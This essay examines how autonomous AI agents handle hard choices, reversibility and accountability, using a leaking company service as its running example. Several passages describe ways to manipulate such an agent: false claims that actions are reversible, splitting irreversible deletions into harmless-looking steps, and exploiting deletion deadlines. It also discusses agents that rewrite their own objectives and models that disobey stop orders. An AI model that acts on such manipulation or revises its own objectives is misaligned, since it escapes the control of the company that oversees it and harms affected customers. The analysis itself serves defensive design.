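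The reason for the failure in these control tasks also applies to company servers. An agent can't learn to recover from a state if recovery is impossible. Its designers can do more good by making changes to its environment reversible, for instance with backups the agent has no permission to delete and a delay before any deletion takes effect.

### What a reversible choice can still destroy

Nobody can undo an action completely, because nobody can get the time back. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, says that someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets that working time back, and a country that delays drilling for oil by five years never gets the oil at the earlier time. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a forum post, concludes that reversibility is a matter of degree. The agent therefore needs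 to estimate k for each action, not just label it "reversible" or "irreversible".

Waiting can also cause harm that can't be undone. Sunstein contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn", and in climate policy he thinks early precautions may preserve more flexibility than waiting for better evidence. Similarly, an agent can shut down a service that is leaking records and investigate afterwards. If it paused to think because it assumed pausing is always reversible, more records would leak every minute.

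A choice that one person can easily reverse may be final for another. The company can restart its service tomorrow, but by then a surgeon who needed a patient's records tonight will have operated without them. The measures described above make this problem worse, because reachability depends on what the agent itself can do. If the agent holds the only key that restarts the service, the shutdown is fully reversible under relative reachability, even though no human could reverse it. The agent should instead count a step as reversible only if the people affected, or someone acting for them, can undo it in time without the agent's help.

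Some choices have no reversible option. A donated liver goes to one patient or the other, and if the agent waits too long, the liver will be of no use to either. Trying to prevent one irreversible loss can also mean accepting another, as when a government spends money on equipment that has only one use. Sunstein distinguishes option value from a second sense of "irreversible", in which a loss such as the extinction of a species is special because nothing else is quite like what is lost. He says this sense calls for a certain way of thinking about such losses, but not for any particular action. When both options destroy something irreplaceable, a preference for reversible actions gives the agent no guidance, and it needs another strategy.

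### Rules for agents in use

OpenAI (2025) discusses an assistant that misunderstands its task and deletes the user's files in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. OpenAI says the assistant should work out which of its actions depend heavily on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions where appropriate. For mistakes in carrying out a task it has understood, OpenAI's advice includes controlling side effects, expressing uncertainty and staying within bounds. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents have to fill in missing details themselves while "carefully controlling real-world side effects".

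This is good advice for an agent that may have misread its instructions, but in the leak the agent may have read them correctly and still have no ranking of its options. A clarifying question then helps only if somebody is awake and has an answer. For such cases the company has to say which effects it regards as irreversible and how much it will give up to avoid them.

Sunstein reports that the US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to describe any resources that a proposed action would permanently use up, and that courts have insisted they do so before committing those resources. An agent could do the same before each consequential step by recording what nobody will be able to undo, who would bear that loss, who could undo the rest, how long they would have, and what they would lose by undoing it. For a shutdown, the entry might read "hospital loses access until restart;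 on-call engineer can restart in ten minutes". For a patch, it would include the number of records likely to leak.

### How predictable the agent becomes, and how to fool it

If the company publishes a list of actions it counts as reversible, others can predict the agent's choices well. The hospital would know that a leak of personal data would lead to a shutdown, and could keep its own copy of the records it needs. Predictions are less reliable if the agent estimates reversibility for itself, since a new estimate could change its choice even if what the company wants stays the same.

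Over many cases, always preferring the reversible action also favours privacy over service. People can often make up for lost service but can never make leaked records private again, so an agent that follows this rule will shut down the service in nearly every leak. That creates an accidental policy, which flipping a coin would avoid. A company that is content with this policy should adopt it openly.

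An interim shutdown can become permanent in a similar way. If the agent also follows the status quo rule and treats the stopped service as its new baseline, it may refuse to restart the service. The company should therefore exclude interim states from the baseline.

Someone who wants a particular outcome can exploit the agent by making the desired action look reversible. Suppose k is 0.2, so that shutting down first averages 6.2. The supplier who wants the patch tells the agent that whoever receives the leaked records will delete them on request, so that patching can be undone at a loss of only 0.1. If the agent believes him, patching first seems to score 6.4 if the principal settles on 0.6 and 6.1 if she settles on 0.4. That averages 6.25, so the agent patches, although the true average is 6.0. The supplier could also exaggerate how hard it is to restart the service, because shutting down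 first loses its advantage over patching if the agent believes k is above 0.6.

An attacker can also split an irreversible act into steps that each look harmless. Deleting last night's backup seems safe while another copy exists, and deleting that copy seems safe if the agent thinks the backup still exists. The agent needs to judge the whole series and keep a record of what it has already removed. Attackers can exploit time limits too. If a storage provider keeps deleted files for 30 days, an attacker who delays the review until day 31 makes the deletion permanent without touching the files.

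The agent should not rely on anyone's word that an action can be undone, especially the word of someone who benefits from it. Where it can, it should test the reversal beforehand, for example by restoring a few files from the backup and checking that they open. It cannot run such a test for leaked records, and it should give no weight to a promise to delete them. If an action can be undone only until a certain date, someone must review it before then. If no one reviews it in time, the agent should extend the period or restore the files.

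## Committing to one option and standing by the reason

An agent can't keep a choice open if nobody can undo either option. It may also face the same choice many times, for example if the company's services kept leaking. The company could decide that its customers' privacy comes before keeping a service running. The agent would then choose shutting down (B) over patching (A), and the company could tell the hospital why. Chang thinks people can give themselves a reason like this by an act of will. It is less clear whether software can, or needs to, do the same.

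### How a commitment creates a reason

In *Hard Choices*, Chang classifies reasons by their source as well as their content. Given reasons come from facts that don't depend on the person's will, such as the fact that a career pays well. Will-based reasons come from the person's own commitment. For someone choosing between philosophy and law, the account works like this:

1. She weighs the given reasons. Philosophy offers intellectual excitement and law offers financial security, and the two careers turn out to be on a par.
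2. She puts herself behind one feature of one option, for example the excitement of philosophy. Chang compares this to committing to a spouse, a cause or learning the piano.
3. The excitement was already a given reason for choosing philosophy. It now becomes a will-based reason too.
4. Counting both kinds of reason, she may now have most reason to become a philosopher.

Someone else with the same given reasons could commit to financial security and so have most reason to become a lawyer. Neither person would be making a mistake, and Chang thinks such choices partly make people who they are.

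People can also drift into law without committing to it. They may choose it because it is the easiest path or because it will please their parents, without standing behind either feature. Chang regards drifting as rational, since the given reasons permit either career. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) warns that drifting can be dangerous when the ethical stakes are high. He cites the main character of Camus's novel *The Stranger*, who drifts into murder. But murder was never on a par with the alternatives, so the example shows the danger of ignoring given reasons rather than the danger of drifting. A company that drifts between A and B does nothing that its values forbid, but it has no answer when a customer later asks why it patched.

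### Whether willing something can make it a reason

It seems suspicious that a person could create a reason just by deciding to have one. Philosophers call this worry the bootstrapping objection, after the idea of lifting oneself by one's own bootstraps.

Chang makes a similar complaint about Raz. He holds that someone who can't rank a pear and a banana may rationally take the pear because they want it. In *Hard Choices*, she replies that if the desire mattered to the comparison from the start, Raz counts it twice, and if it didn't, he has changed the question. The same dilemma threatens her own account, in which intellectual excitement counts once as a given reason and again because someone wills it. She can answer that these are two reasons because they have different sources, but that assumes the will can be a source of reasons, which is the point in dispute.

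Chang's argument for this assumption has three steps. First, committing involves willing something to be a reason, so it is more than having a belief, a desire, an intention or a plan. Second, someone who wills this presupposes that they can make it a reason, just as someone who stipulates the meaning of a new word presupposes that they can give it one. Third, it is implausible that some rule independent of the will gives people a reason whenever they do something that presupposes they can create reasons. Chang concludes that if commitments change our reasons, the will itself is the source of the change. The argument rules out a rival explanation of how commitments work, but because its conclusion is conditional, a sceptic can still say that they don't change our reasons at all.

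Chang has a better answer to the worry that people could will themselves a reason to do anything. Some followers of Kant ground all practical reasons in the will, and then struggle to explain why nobody can will a reason to commit murder. On Chang's account, will-based reasons can apply only when the given reasons are on a par. No commitment could justify doing nothing about the leak (C), for example, because the company's values already rule it out. Bootstrapping is harmless under this limit, although how it works remains mysterious.

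Queloz, in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, holds that people can settle a hard choice without an act of will, by discovering which considerations matter more to them. These priorities may be fully formed beforehand or take shape only as the person deliberates. This account fits the experience of many people who have chosen a career, and it explains how a decision can be more or less true to the person who makes it. But if the priorities were already fully formed, the person merely didn't know their own mind, and the epistemic view would describe their situation better than parity does.

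### Why a commitment of this kind doesn't bind

Unlike a promise, a commitment in Chang's account doesn't need another person to receive it. A promise also triggers a reason that already existed under the rule that people should keep their promises.

She also distinguishes commitments from what decision theorists call resolute choice, in which someone adopts a plan and treats it as binding later. In her example, a woman commits to building a life with George, until then a casual fling. The woman can withdraw that commitment a moment later if she no longer stands behind his needs. If she has married him in the meantime, she may owe him alimony, but that given reason comes from the marriage.

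An agent that committed in exactly this way could fall into the money pump described earlier. It could commit to privacy at midnight, giving up the better patch (A+) for a shutdown, then commit to service at one o'clock and go back to patching, when only the original patch (A) is available. It would have a new reason for each step and still end up with a worse patch. Resolute choice prevents this loss because the agent keeps to its first plan. For most purposes, the company therefore needs the agent's decision to still hold the next day, a part of commitment that Chang leaves out.

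### Goodman's hard limit

Goodman argues that hard choices set a limit on AI that no technical progress can remove. Every application of machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces the merits of each result to a single number. Numbers can only be higher, lower or equal, so they can't represent options that are on a par. Because some problems involve hard choices, Goodman thinks we can know in advance that AI can't "solve everything else", which Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, once described as the company's goal after solving intelligence.

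He makes a related argument against inverse reinforcement learning, a method that infers what people value from how they behave. If people partly create their reasons when they choose, their earlier behaviour can't reveal a preference they didn't yet have. He cites behavioural research suggesting that people often construct preferences only when someone asks for them.

The argument about objective functions has the same weakness as Wang's argument about optimisers, since an engineer can store a range of weights instead of a single one. Goodman's point about behaviour is sounder, because a system that watches the company's engineers could learn the range from 0.4 to 0.6 but not a priority that the company hasn't adopted yet.

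His main example is an algorithm that recommends job candidates and has to treat men and women fairly. Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and Kleinberg and colleagues proved that three attractive conditions are in general incompatible. The first is that predictions should be accurate for each sex. The second is that suitable men and suitable women should get the same average score, and the third is that unsuitable men and unsuitable women should too. Suppose 60% of the men who apply and 40% of the women would do the job well, and the algorithm has no other information about them. To be accurate, it has to give each man a score of 0.6 and each woman 0.4, but then a suitable woman scores lower than a suitable man.

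Goodman concludes that the definitions are on a par. His proof shows only that they can't all be satisfied at once, and many choices with a clear best answer also involve giving something up. To show parity, he would need something like the small-improvement test for a particular use, such as hiring nurses. He is more convincing when he argues that people should choose the definition, because the choice expresses what they think matters, and that an AI system can then apply it. He also suspects that organisations have made little use of fairness research because, without legislation, they are reluctant to commit to any definition.

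### Authority to decide

Laitinen and Sahlgren give a different reason why robots can't commit. People have normative powers, meaning they can create reasons or duties by deciding something, as a person does by making a promise or a committee does by voting. A robot may end up doing one thing instead of another, but it has no will to exercise and no personal autonomy that others must respect, so its choice gives nobody a new reason.

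They also doubt that designers can supply the commitment in advance. Suppose designers program a robot to take P over R whenever the two are on a par. The robot then no longer recognises the choice as hard, because its settings rank P higher. If it meets R+, a slightly improved R, the programmed preference for P over R doesn't determine whether it should choose P or R+. The designers may also lack the authority to decide, just as nobody can make a committee's decision for it beforehand. Someone who builds a faulty voting machine has power over an election, but lacks the voters' normative power to decide it.

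Users have the authority to choose, but Laitinen and Sahlgren argue that an autonomous robot's choices aren't its users' choices. Letting users adjust the settings doesn't solve the problem, since the values they enter can conflict too. A user could decide each case by remote control, but then the robot would no longer be fully autonomous.

The objection about authority is right about designers who act without permission, but less convincing about the people who run the company. Committees adopt standing rules for cases they haven't seen, and courts and staff treat those rules as the committee's own decisions. A company that decides in March how to treat leaks of personal data has exercised its authority, even if the next leak happens in June. The objection still holds for cases the rule doesn't cover, because the company hasn't decided those.

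Queloz takes the point about ownership further, arguing that even if an AI model perfectly predicted which considerations people find relevant, the person acting would still have to decide what she should do in light of them. Resolving to do whatever the model recommends wouldn't settle this, because she would still have to decide whether to act now or later, and how. This is a good argument about advice, but it is weaker when software carries out the action itself, because no person then has to act on the recommendation. The company still has to decide whether to let the software act on its behalf and which priority it should follow, and the model can't make that decision the company's own.

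### Wang's Resolution Problem

Wang argues that an agent that can recognise an unranked pair, for example by using the jury of reward models, still faces the Resolution Problem. An agent resolves a hard choice, in his sense, when it goes from having no preference to having one through deliberation that changes the agent itself. Tossing a coin or dropping all but one of the reward models produces a choice without this kind of deliberation.

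People can moderate their desires and reorder their priorities. Wang takes it as a fact that no known technology lets AI agents change their objectives in a similar way. Some systems modify their own reward functions, but humans design the higher-level process that governs the changes to suit human purposes.

This standard is very high. A hospital manager who settles a hard choice about beds also works under rules and for purposes that other people set, and we would still say that she resolved it. An agent can also change what guides its later choices without any new technology. If it can edit a file of instructions that it reads at the start of each task, it can write "privacy before service" in the file and follow that rule in later tasks. Wang would probably not count this as resolving the choice, but it would change how the agent treats customers.

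Wang gives several reasons against building agents that can revise their own objectives. The agents might come to pursue goals that conflict with ours. Resolving a hard choice requires only limited changes to an agent's objectives, but he thinks the line between limited and unlimited freedom to revise them may be hard to draw. People may also be entitled to make some trade-offs themselves, even if software could make them competently. And an agent's decisions are already hard to explain, and would be harder to explain if its objectives kept changing.

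Wang also gives reasons for an agent to settle its own hard choices, though he doesn't reach a verdict. Some cases may suit neither a human decision nor a random one. An agent that settled these choices itself might also be easier to trust and to align with values that have no fixed exchange rate. A random draw makes the choice independent of the agent's internal state, so Wang thinks that if anyone ever holds AI agents accountable for such choices, the agents will have to resolve those choices themselves.

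The case against letting an agent commit to one option is currently stronger. The benefits depend on cases where neither asking people nor choosing at random would work, and a company can often handle those cases by deciding in advance. The objection about limits applies less to an agent that may only choose a priority within a range it can't edit, because a simple program can check each change against the range. But the objection about entitlement applies even if the agent is perfectly safe.

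These arguments ask for quite different things, and only some of them need a will:

| What the agent would have to do | What this takes | Is a recorded priority enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Give itself a new reason, as in *Hard Choices* | A will | No |
| Represent options that one number can't rank (Goodman) | A range of weights | Yes, if the agent keeps the range as well |
| Decide on other people's behalf (Laitinen and Sahlgren) | Authority | Only if someone with authority adopts it |
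| Change its own objectives by deliberating (Wang) | Freedom to revise them | No |
| Choose the same way in similar cases and state why | A stable record | Yes |

A company that wants its leaks handled consistently needs the approach in the last row and someone with the authority to adopt the priority. An agent could also choose the priority itself, such as by tossing a coin once between "privacy first" and "service first" and keeping the result. That would be stable and require no will, but the agent should then record that it chose by coin toss.

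### What a recorded priority can settle

The record can work like a precedent in law, where a court follows the reason for an earlier decision in similar cases. The agent would use it as follows:

1. When someone with authority settles a hard choice, the agent records the answer as described earlier, along with the facts of the case.
2. In a new case, the agent first rules out the options that its values rank lower. The priority applies only to what is left, just as Chang lets commitments operate only where given reasons leave the choice open.
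3. If the case is similar in the recorded respects, the agent applies the priority and names the precedent.
4. If the case differs in a respect that could matter, the agent treats it as new.

The company needs the agent to follow precedent, carrying the reason for one choice over to other cases, because otherwise two similar leaks could end differently. The agent also needs to make a resolute choice and keep to one plan through the night, or it could switch between patching and shutting down until morning.

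The company can express its priority for privacy by lowering the top of the range of weights. If it allows weights from 0.4 up to but not including 0.5, the original choice is settled, because shutting down (B) beats both patching (A) and restricted mode (D) at every remaining weight. D overtakes B only above 0.55.

But now the agent finds the better patch, A+, which ties with B when service has a weight of about 0.467. B scores higher below that weight and A+ scores higher above it. The narrower range includes weights on both sides, so the pair is unranked again, as Laitinen and Sahlgren predicted. The company had decided that 3 points of privacy were worth 3 points of service. Compared with A+, a shutdown gains only 2.8 points of privacy and loses 3.2 of service, so the earlier decision doesn't settle this choice.

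They suggest that new reasons may only move the hard cases elsewhere. In the leak example, the commitment also reduces their number. Before it, a patch was unranked against B if its scores were between 0.6 below A's and 0.6 above them. Afterwards, only patches that score above A by less than 0.6 are unranked against B. The commitment halves both the range of weights and the range of hard cases. The hard cases disappear only if the company allows a single weight.

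The money pump likewise shifts to a different starting point. The agent will no longer swap B for A, but if it starts with a patch 0.4 better than A, its values still permit it to swap that patch for B and then B for A+, which is 0.2 worse than the patch it started with.

Alternatively, the company can keep the range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6 and add a rule that the agent chooses the option with more privacy when those weights don't rank two options.

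| Pair | Original range | Narrower range | Original range with the deadlock rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | unranked | B | B |
| D and B | unranked | B | B |
| A+ and B | unranked | unranked | B |
| A+ and D | unranked | unranked | D |
| A with 0.7 added to both scores, and B | the patch | the patch | the patch |

The rule "privacy breaks deadlocks" leaves no gaps here because, with two values, whenever two options are unranked, the one with more privacy has the higher total at w = 0.4. The rule therefore makes the same choices as fixing the weight at 0.4, apart from exact ties. It sounds modest, so the company may not notice that it has chosen the most privacy-friendly end of the range it allows. If someone judges the result at w = 0.6, the agent's total is 0.6 lower each time it shuts down instead of making patch A.

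With three or more values, the rule can also produce a cycle. X may beat Y under every weight, while the other two pairs are unranked and privacy favours Z over X and Y over Z. An agent that accepted swaps one at a time could then move from X to Z to Y and end up with a worse option than it started with, so it also has to remember which options it has given up.

The deadlock rule has an advantage over fixing w at 0.4 because the agent keeps the original range and the priority as separate records. It can then report that the company's values didn't rank the options and that it used the priority to choose. This answers the objection that a programmed robot no longer recognises the choice as hard.

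### Who should make the commitment

An agent that commits for itself can do so at once and knows the details of the case, but it has no authority over how the company treats its customers. Many copies of the agent may also be running, and if each chooses its own priority, one customer's service stays up while another's goes down in an identical leak, even though each copy's own record is consistent.

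The developer can write a priority into a constitution or specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, and train the model to follow it. This can be a genuine commitment by the developer, and it applies to every copy of the model. Wang says such training doesn't equip the model for hard choices, because it settles the trade-offs beforehand through a reward that is still a single number. A principle of protecting privacy and keeping services running doesn't set how much of one to give up for the other, so training produces some exchange rate, possibly one that nobody chose. The developer also serves many companies, and a hospital and a games company may reasonably want different priorities.

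The company that deploys the agent is usually in a better position to set the priority. It knows what its services are for, it can change the priority when circumstances change, and it has to deal with the customers afterwards. But it has an interest in the answer. A company that loses revenue during an outage may find reasons to put service first, while the people whose records leak have no say.

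In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019) describe hard choices as moments when the communities that a system affects may clash and someone has to specify new criteria for developing it. They want the people affected to take part in these choices. They compare the new criteria to Chang's will-based reasons and use her idea of parity to find such moments, but they don't claim that it is the best theory of value.

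Dobbe and colleagues use the example of Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used it to compare photographs of members of Congress with a set of arrest photographs. The service wrongly matched some of the members, and 40% of those were people of colour, which the ACLU called disproportionate. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommended for such a serious use. Dobbe and colleagues argue that the two sides meant different things by safety. Amazon judged the system by what it had agreed with its clients, while the ACLU judged it by the risk to anyone the police might wrongly identify. More accurate software wouldn't settle which standard should apply.

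Dobbe and colleagues propose "sociotechnical commitments", which developers make while designing, training and deploying a system. Developers would make the unavoidable trade-offs explicit, consider more designs where that could ease a conflict, and keep talking to the people affected about what the system is for. The process would include channels for dissent before, during and after each commitment. Dobbe and colleagues add that developers can't avoid these choices by staying neutral, which Chang would call drifting, because neutrality favours existing arrangements.

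Their proposal addresses an injustice that the other candidates for making the commitment can easily overlook. It is slow, though, and people may still disagree after thorough discussion, so someone needs the authority to end it. The hospital could not rely on a priority that dissent could reopen at any moment. For the leak, the company could sensibly consult customers and the hospital before adopting a priority, publish the result, and hear objections at fixed dates. The developer would then only need to set outer limits in its document and tell the agent to follow the company's priority within them.

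### Whether a language model will keep to the priority

If the agent runs on a language model, the company can't assume that the model's next answer will follow a priority it stated earlier. Chawla and colleagues found mixtures of orderings, which suggests that some models may rank the same options differently when asked again. But the researchers didn't ask the models to state a priority first, so these results concern preferences that nobody had written down.

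Written instructions probably help. In the tests by Biyani and colleagues, models that could verify the sender rarely disobeyed an order to stop. An order to stop is much simpler than a priority that the model has to interpret, so that low rate of disobedience may be close to the best a company can expect. Even at a 2% failure rate, a model would depart from the priority in about two of every hundred leaks. Models can also read too much into a priority. The models Hosseini and colleagues tested did this with rankings of single items. A model could similarly turn "privacy breaks deadlocks" into "always shut down" and reject a patch that is better under every admissible weight.

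It is safer to let an ordinary program apply the priority to the scores and use the model only to describe the case. The company can test the model's part by replaying past leaks in fresh sessions, with the names changed and the options reordered. The test should include both cases that the priority covers and cases that it doesn't, because an agent that shuts everything down would pass a test made up only of covered cases.

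### Predictability and the pull of the first case

Before the company commits, even someone who knows its values can't tell whether the service will be up tonight. Afterwards, the hospital can work it out from the published priority. Goodman regards inconsistent preferences as a mark of agency and quotes Emerson on "a foolish consistency". That may be a good defence of a person who changes her mind about her career, but it doesn't help a customer whose records leaked because an agent chose differently from the night before.

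A settled priority also protects the agent against repeated requests, slanted descriptions of the options and last-minute pressure, because none of these changes which consideration comes first. However, people will instead try to influence the agent when it commits, and success then is worth much more because it decides later cases too. For example, if a company has ten leaks a year and treats its first repair as a precedent, a supplier who sways that choice gets orders for ten patches instead of one.

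He could do this honestly by choosing, as the first case the managers discuss, one in which a surgeon needs the records that night. If the first case had the same scores but involved a patient whose diagnosis became public, they might put privacy first. The company can reduce this effect by deciding a batch of varied past cases, written up by someone with no stake in the outcome, before it adopts any rule.

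Once the priority exists, the easiest way to manipulate the agent is to misdescribe the facts that trigger it. If the rule covers leaks of "personal data", the supplier may tell the agent that the records are only "usage statistics". The company should therefore define "personal data" by what the records contain and have the agent check a sample itself.

Priorities can also shift without anyone attacking them. Suppose the agent lowers the top of its range after each decision. Choosing B over A lowers it to 0.5, choosing B over A+ lowers it to 0.467, and choosing B over a patch 0.2 better still lowers it to 0.433. Each step follows naturally from the one before, but after three nights the company holds nearly the most extreme view it allows, although nobody proposed that. If the agent could also edit the lower limit, the top could fall below 0.4.

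The company can guard against this by keeping the original range where the agent can't change it and having the agent compare each new precedent with both that range and the last decision. The agent may suggest a new priority, but only someone with authority should adopt it. The priority should expire on a set date unless the company renews it.

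## Who answers for the outcome

Suppose the agent patches a leaking service (A), and a customer's diagnosis gets out before the patch is in place. A month later it shuts down a similar service (B), and a surgeon can't open a patient's records in time. The customer and the patient both want someone to answer for what happened, but "answer for" can mean several things.

The agent and the people who built and deployed it all caused both outcomes, but this alone doesn't show that any of them did wrong. Someone may owe the customer an explanation, and anyone who did wrong without a good excuse may deserve blame. Someone may also owe her compensation even if no one is to blame, because a company can owe money for damage that none of its staff could have prevented.

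*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) separates explanation from blame. Someone who asks why a friend turned down a job offer, for example, may only want to understand. The paper calls the duty to answer such questions moral accountability, and the duty of public bodies to explain their actions to citizens public accountability. It also describes active responsibility, the duty of people who design or use a system to make sure, before anything goes wrong, that the system doesn't harm others.

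### The responsibility gap

When an ordinary machine causes harm, people usually hold the operator responsible if the machine worked as its manual described, and the manufacturer if it didn't. Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that this practice fails for machines that learn. On his account, people are responsible only for what they control, and control requires that they know the relevant facts, can decide freely, and have suitable alternatives to choose from.

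One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory, so nobody there could have predicted the delay. The lift also learns by trial and error, which makes some errors unavoidable. Matthias uses the term "responsibility gap" for cases in which nobody has enough control to be responsible. He thinks society must either stop using such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face the gap.

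Friedman, in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, divides the replies into those that doubt the gap exists, those that accept it without much concern, and those that treat it as a real problem. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, describes several of them. Sven Nyholm argues that people can be responsible for machines they supervise, just as they can for other people working under their direction. Daniel Tigard thinks that if a machine can't deserve blame and nobody can trace the harm to a human, the demand for someone to blame is simply misplaced. Christian List suggests treating some AI systems like group agents and holding the systems themselves responsible. (This would not help the customer much unless the system also had money to pay her.)

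Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the problem is older than learning machines. Large bureaucracies have long made it hard to find a culprit, because many people each contribute a little. An automated car has a driver, a manufacturer, software suppliers and regulators, and it may learn from data produced by other drivers. After a crash, each of them may have a good excuse. How serious this problem is depends partly on what blame is for. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of the dispute to an older disagreement about how much weight to give reactions such as resentment.

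Matthias concedes that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling the lift without proper warnings, even if it isn't responsible for a particular delay. In the case of the leak, the company may have been unable to predict whether its agent would patch or shut down on a given night. But anyone who looked at the weights' range of 0.4 to 0.6 could have predicted that the agent would sometimes be unable to rank its options. The company can therefore answer for how the agent handles such cases, even when it can't answer for each result.

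### When neither option was the right one

After a bad outcome, people usually complain that someone should have chosen differently. If the agent had made the poor patch from the earlier example, the customer could say that shutting down was better under every weight the company allows. She can't say this about patch A, because the company's values didn't rank it below the shutdown. Those values didn't rank the shutdown below patch A either, so the patient harmed by the shutdown can't make the same complaint.

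A customer harmed by the leak can still complain about how the agent made the choice. Perhaps it didn't read the logs, or it copied a supplier's description of the patch. She can also complain that the person who settled the matter had no authority over customers' privacy, or that nobody has compensated her for a loss she suffered so that other people could keep using the service. She can make any of these complaints without showing that shutting down was better. She may have a separate complaint about whoever caused the leak.

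Danaher's account of tragic choices helps explain the complaint about loss. Drawing on the philosophers Lisa Tessman and Bernard Williams, he calls a choice tragic when moral obligations or values conflict and no decision can reconcile them. A doctor who can save only one of two patients faces such a choice. Some philosophers object that the doctor can't have a duty to do the impossible, or that counting the years of life saved would settle which patient to save. Danaher replies that if he donates to a charity that treats worms in poor countries, the homeless people he could have helped instead are still suffering, however good his reasons were.

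Many unranked choices aren't tragic, including the one between Lisbon and Barcelona. But the leak involves serious claims on both sides, and neither outweighed the other. The customer's claim to privacy therefore still counts after the agent has patched the service, which is a good reason to compensate her even if nobody did wrong. The company should also compensate people for outages. If it pays only for leaks, its managers will have a financial reason to favour shutting down.

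Danaher argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. People cope with a tragic choice by telling themselves it isn't tragic, passing it to someone else, or making it and living with the psychological consequences. Handing the choice to a machine can be a less harmful way of passing it on, but only if people accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible. He limits this claim to some cases and adds that some machines make the burden worse.

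In the case of the leak, this is a reason not to search for an engineer to blame, but it doesn't justify leaving the customer without an explanation or compensation. The company can provide both while accepting that nobody deserves blame. Accepting the gap too easily is also dangerous because, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn, people who can regularly avoid blame have less incentive to prevent harm. A company that could describe every leak as a tragic choice would have less reason to fix the software.

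### When a person gave the answer

By Matthias's conditions, an engineer can make the decision an agent hands her and still have too little control to be responsible for the outcome. Suppose the agent messages her at three in the morning, describes only the patch, and gives her five minutes to approve or refuse it. She doesn't know how many records are at risk, and she can't choose the shutdown.

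The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the nearest human takes the blame, which protects the technology, even though she had little control over it. Approval fatigue makes this more likely, because the log will show that she approved the patch but not that it was the thirtieth request she had received that night.

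Matthias compares having little control to being a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, a sandstorm blocks the view, and the vehicle falls into a hole. He thinks nobody is responsible for that loss. The engineer's case is different because her difficulties were man-made. Someone at the company set the deadline and decided what the message would contain, and that person has to explain why.

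Santoni de Sio and Mecacci recommend designing the whole system, including its people and institutions, for "meaningful human control". Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven had earlier developed this idea into two conditions. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant reasons of the people it serves. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in its design or use must understand what it can do and recognise their own responsibility for its effects.

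An agent can meet the tracking condition without ranking A and B if it rejects doing nothing, recognizes that the company's reasons permit both remaining options, and switches to another patch once that patch is better at every admissible weight. The tracing condition is harder to meet through an engineer who has just woken up. A manager who understood the agent, knew it would face such cases and planned how it should handle them could meet that condition even while asleep. Making one well-informed person responsible for the procedure may therefore achieve more than requiring human approval for every choice.

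### When a coin decided

Wang thinks a random draw partly releases the agent from accountability, because the draw doesn't depend on the agent's internal state. Wang is right about a narrow question. If the customer asks why the agent patched instead of shutting down, the answer is that the coin landed heads, and nothing about the agent explains that.

But the coin toss settled very little. The agent still ruled out doing nothing and concluded that the other options were unranked. A manager decided that a draw was suitable for leaks of medical records and set the odds. She created a one in two risk to this customer's privacy, and she has to answer for that risk however the coin landed. If she had limited draws to leaks of e-mail addresses, this customer's diagnosis would not have been subject to a coin toss.

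Using a coin also doesn't take away an explanation, since a person who merely picked A couldn't have explained the choice either. It may even make it easier to answer honestly, because the company isn't tempted to invent a reason afterwards.

But people do seem to use chance to escape responsibility. Dwenger, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2014), in *Flipping a Coin*, call someone "responsibility averse" if they dislike choosing an option that may turn out worse than another. A coin helps such a person because they can blame it afterwards.

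In one experiment, 69 students chose twice between a single Starbucks voucher and a package of Starbucks and Amazon vouchers. The first choice had a 60% chance of counting and the second a 40% chance. A student who preferred one prize should have named it both times, but 28% gave different answers. Other participants could choose an explicit lottery between two vouchers, and 53% did.

Indifference could explain some of these answers, since the prizes had similar values. But in a separate group that chose only once, 81% took the package, while 64% of the group that chose twice took it on their second choice. The chance to name a different prize apparently changed what people chose.

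Dwenger and colleagues found a similar pattern in applications to German universities. The central clearing house for medicine and several other subjects used more than one admission procedure, and applicants ranked universities separately for each. An applicant who submitted conflicting lists left it partly to chance which list would count. The researchers excluded from their analysis everyone who had a strategic reason to vary the lists or could safely ignore one of them. Of the 8,508 applicants who remained, 14% had submitted conflicting lists.

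This affected where people studied. For part of the period, the researchers could work out what would have happened if these applicants had submitted the same list both times. In that case, 87% would have got the first choice on the list they gave for the last procedure, compared with the 66% who did. The published version, *Flipping a coin* (2018), adds a survey confirming that applicants chose the random allocation intentionally.

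These results are good evidence that some people want chance to decide, even when they may lose by it. They are weaker evidence about managers who use chance to avoid criticism, because the applicants were choosing for themselves and nobody would punish them. Dwenger and colleagues mention an experiment by Bartling and Fischbacher that is closer to the company's situation. In it, delegating to a random device took away responsibility in much the same way as delegating to another person. If a company's customers react like this, a coin may protect its managers from blame even when they should not have used one.

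People affected by a lottery may also dislike it. In *Rituals of Reason*, Bouacida and Foucart (2022) asked 1,324 online workers to vote on how to give a bonus to half of each group. 61% voted against a lottery when the alternative was a version of rock-paper-scissors or guessing which paintings one of the researchers preferred. These games were just as unpredictable as the lottery, but they looked a little like tests of merit. Only 43% preferred an obviously arbitrary computer procedure to the lottery.

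A company that knows this may be tempted to present a coin flip as the output of an impressive scoring system. The customer might find the result easier to accept, but the explanation would be false, and she couldn't object to the coin flip because she wouldn't know about it.

### Defaults, reversible steps and priorities

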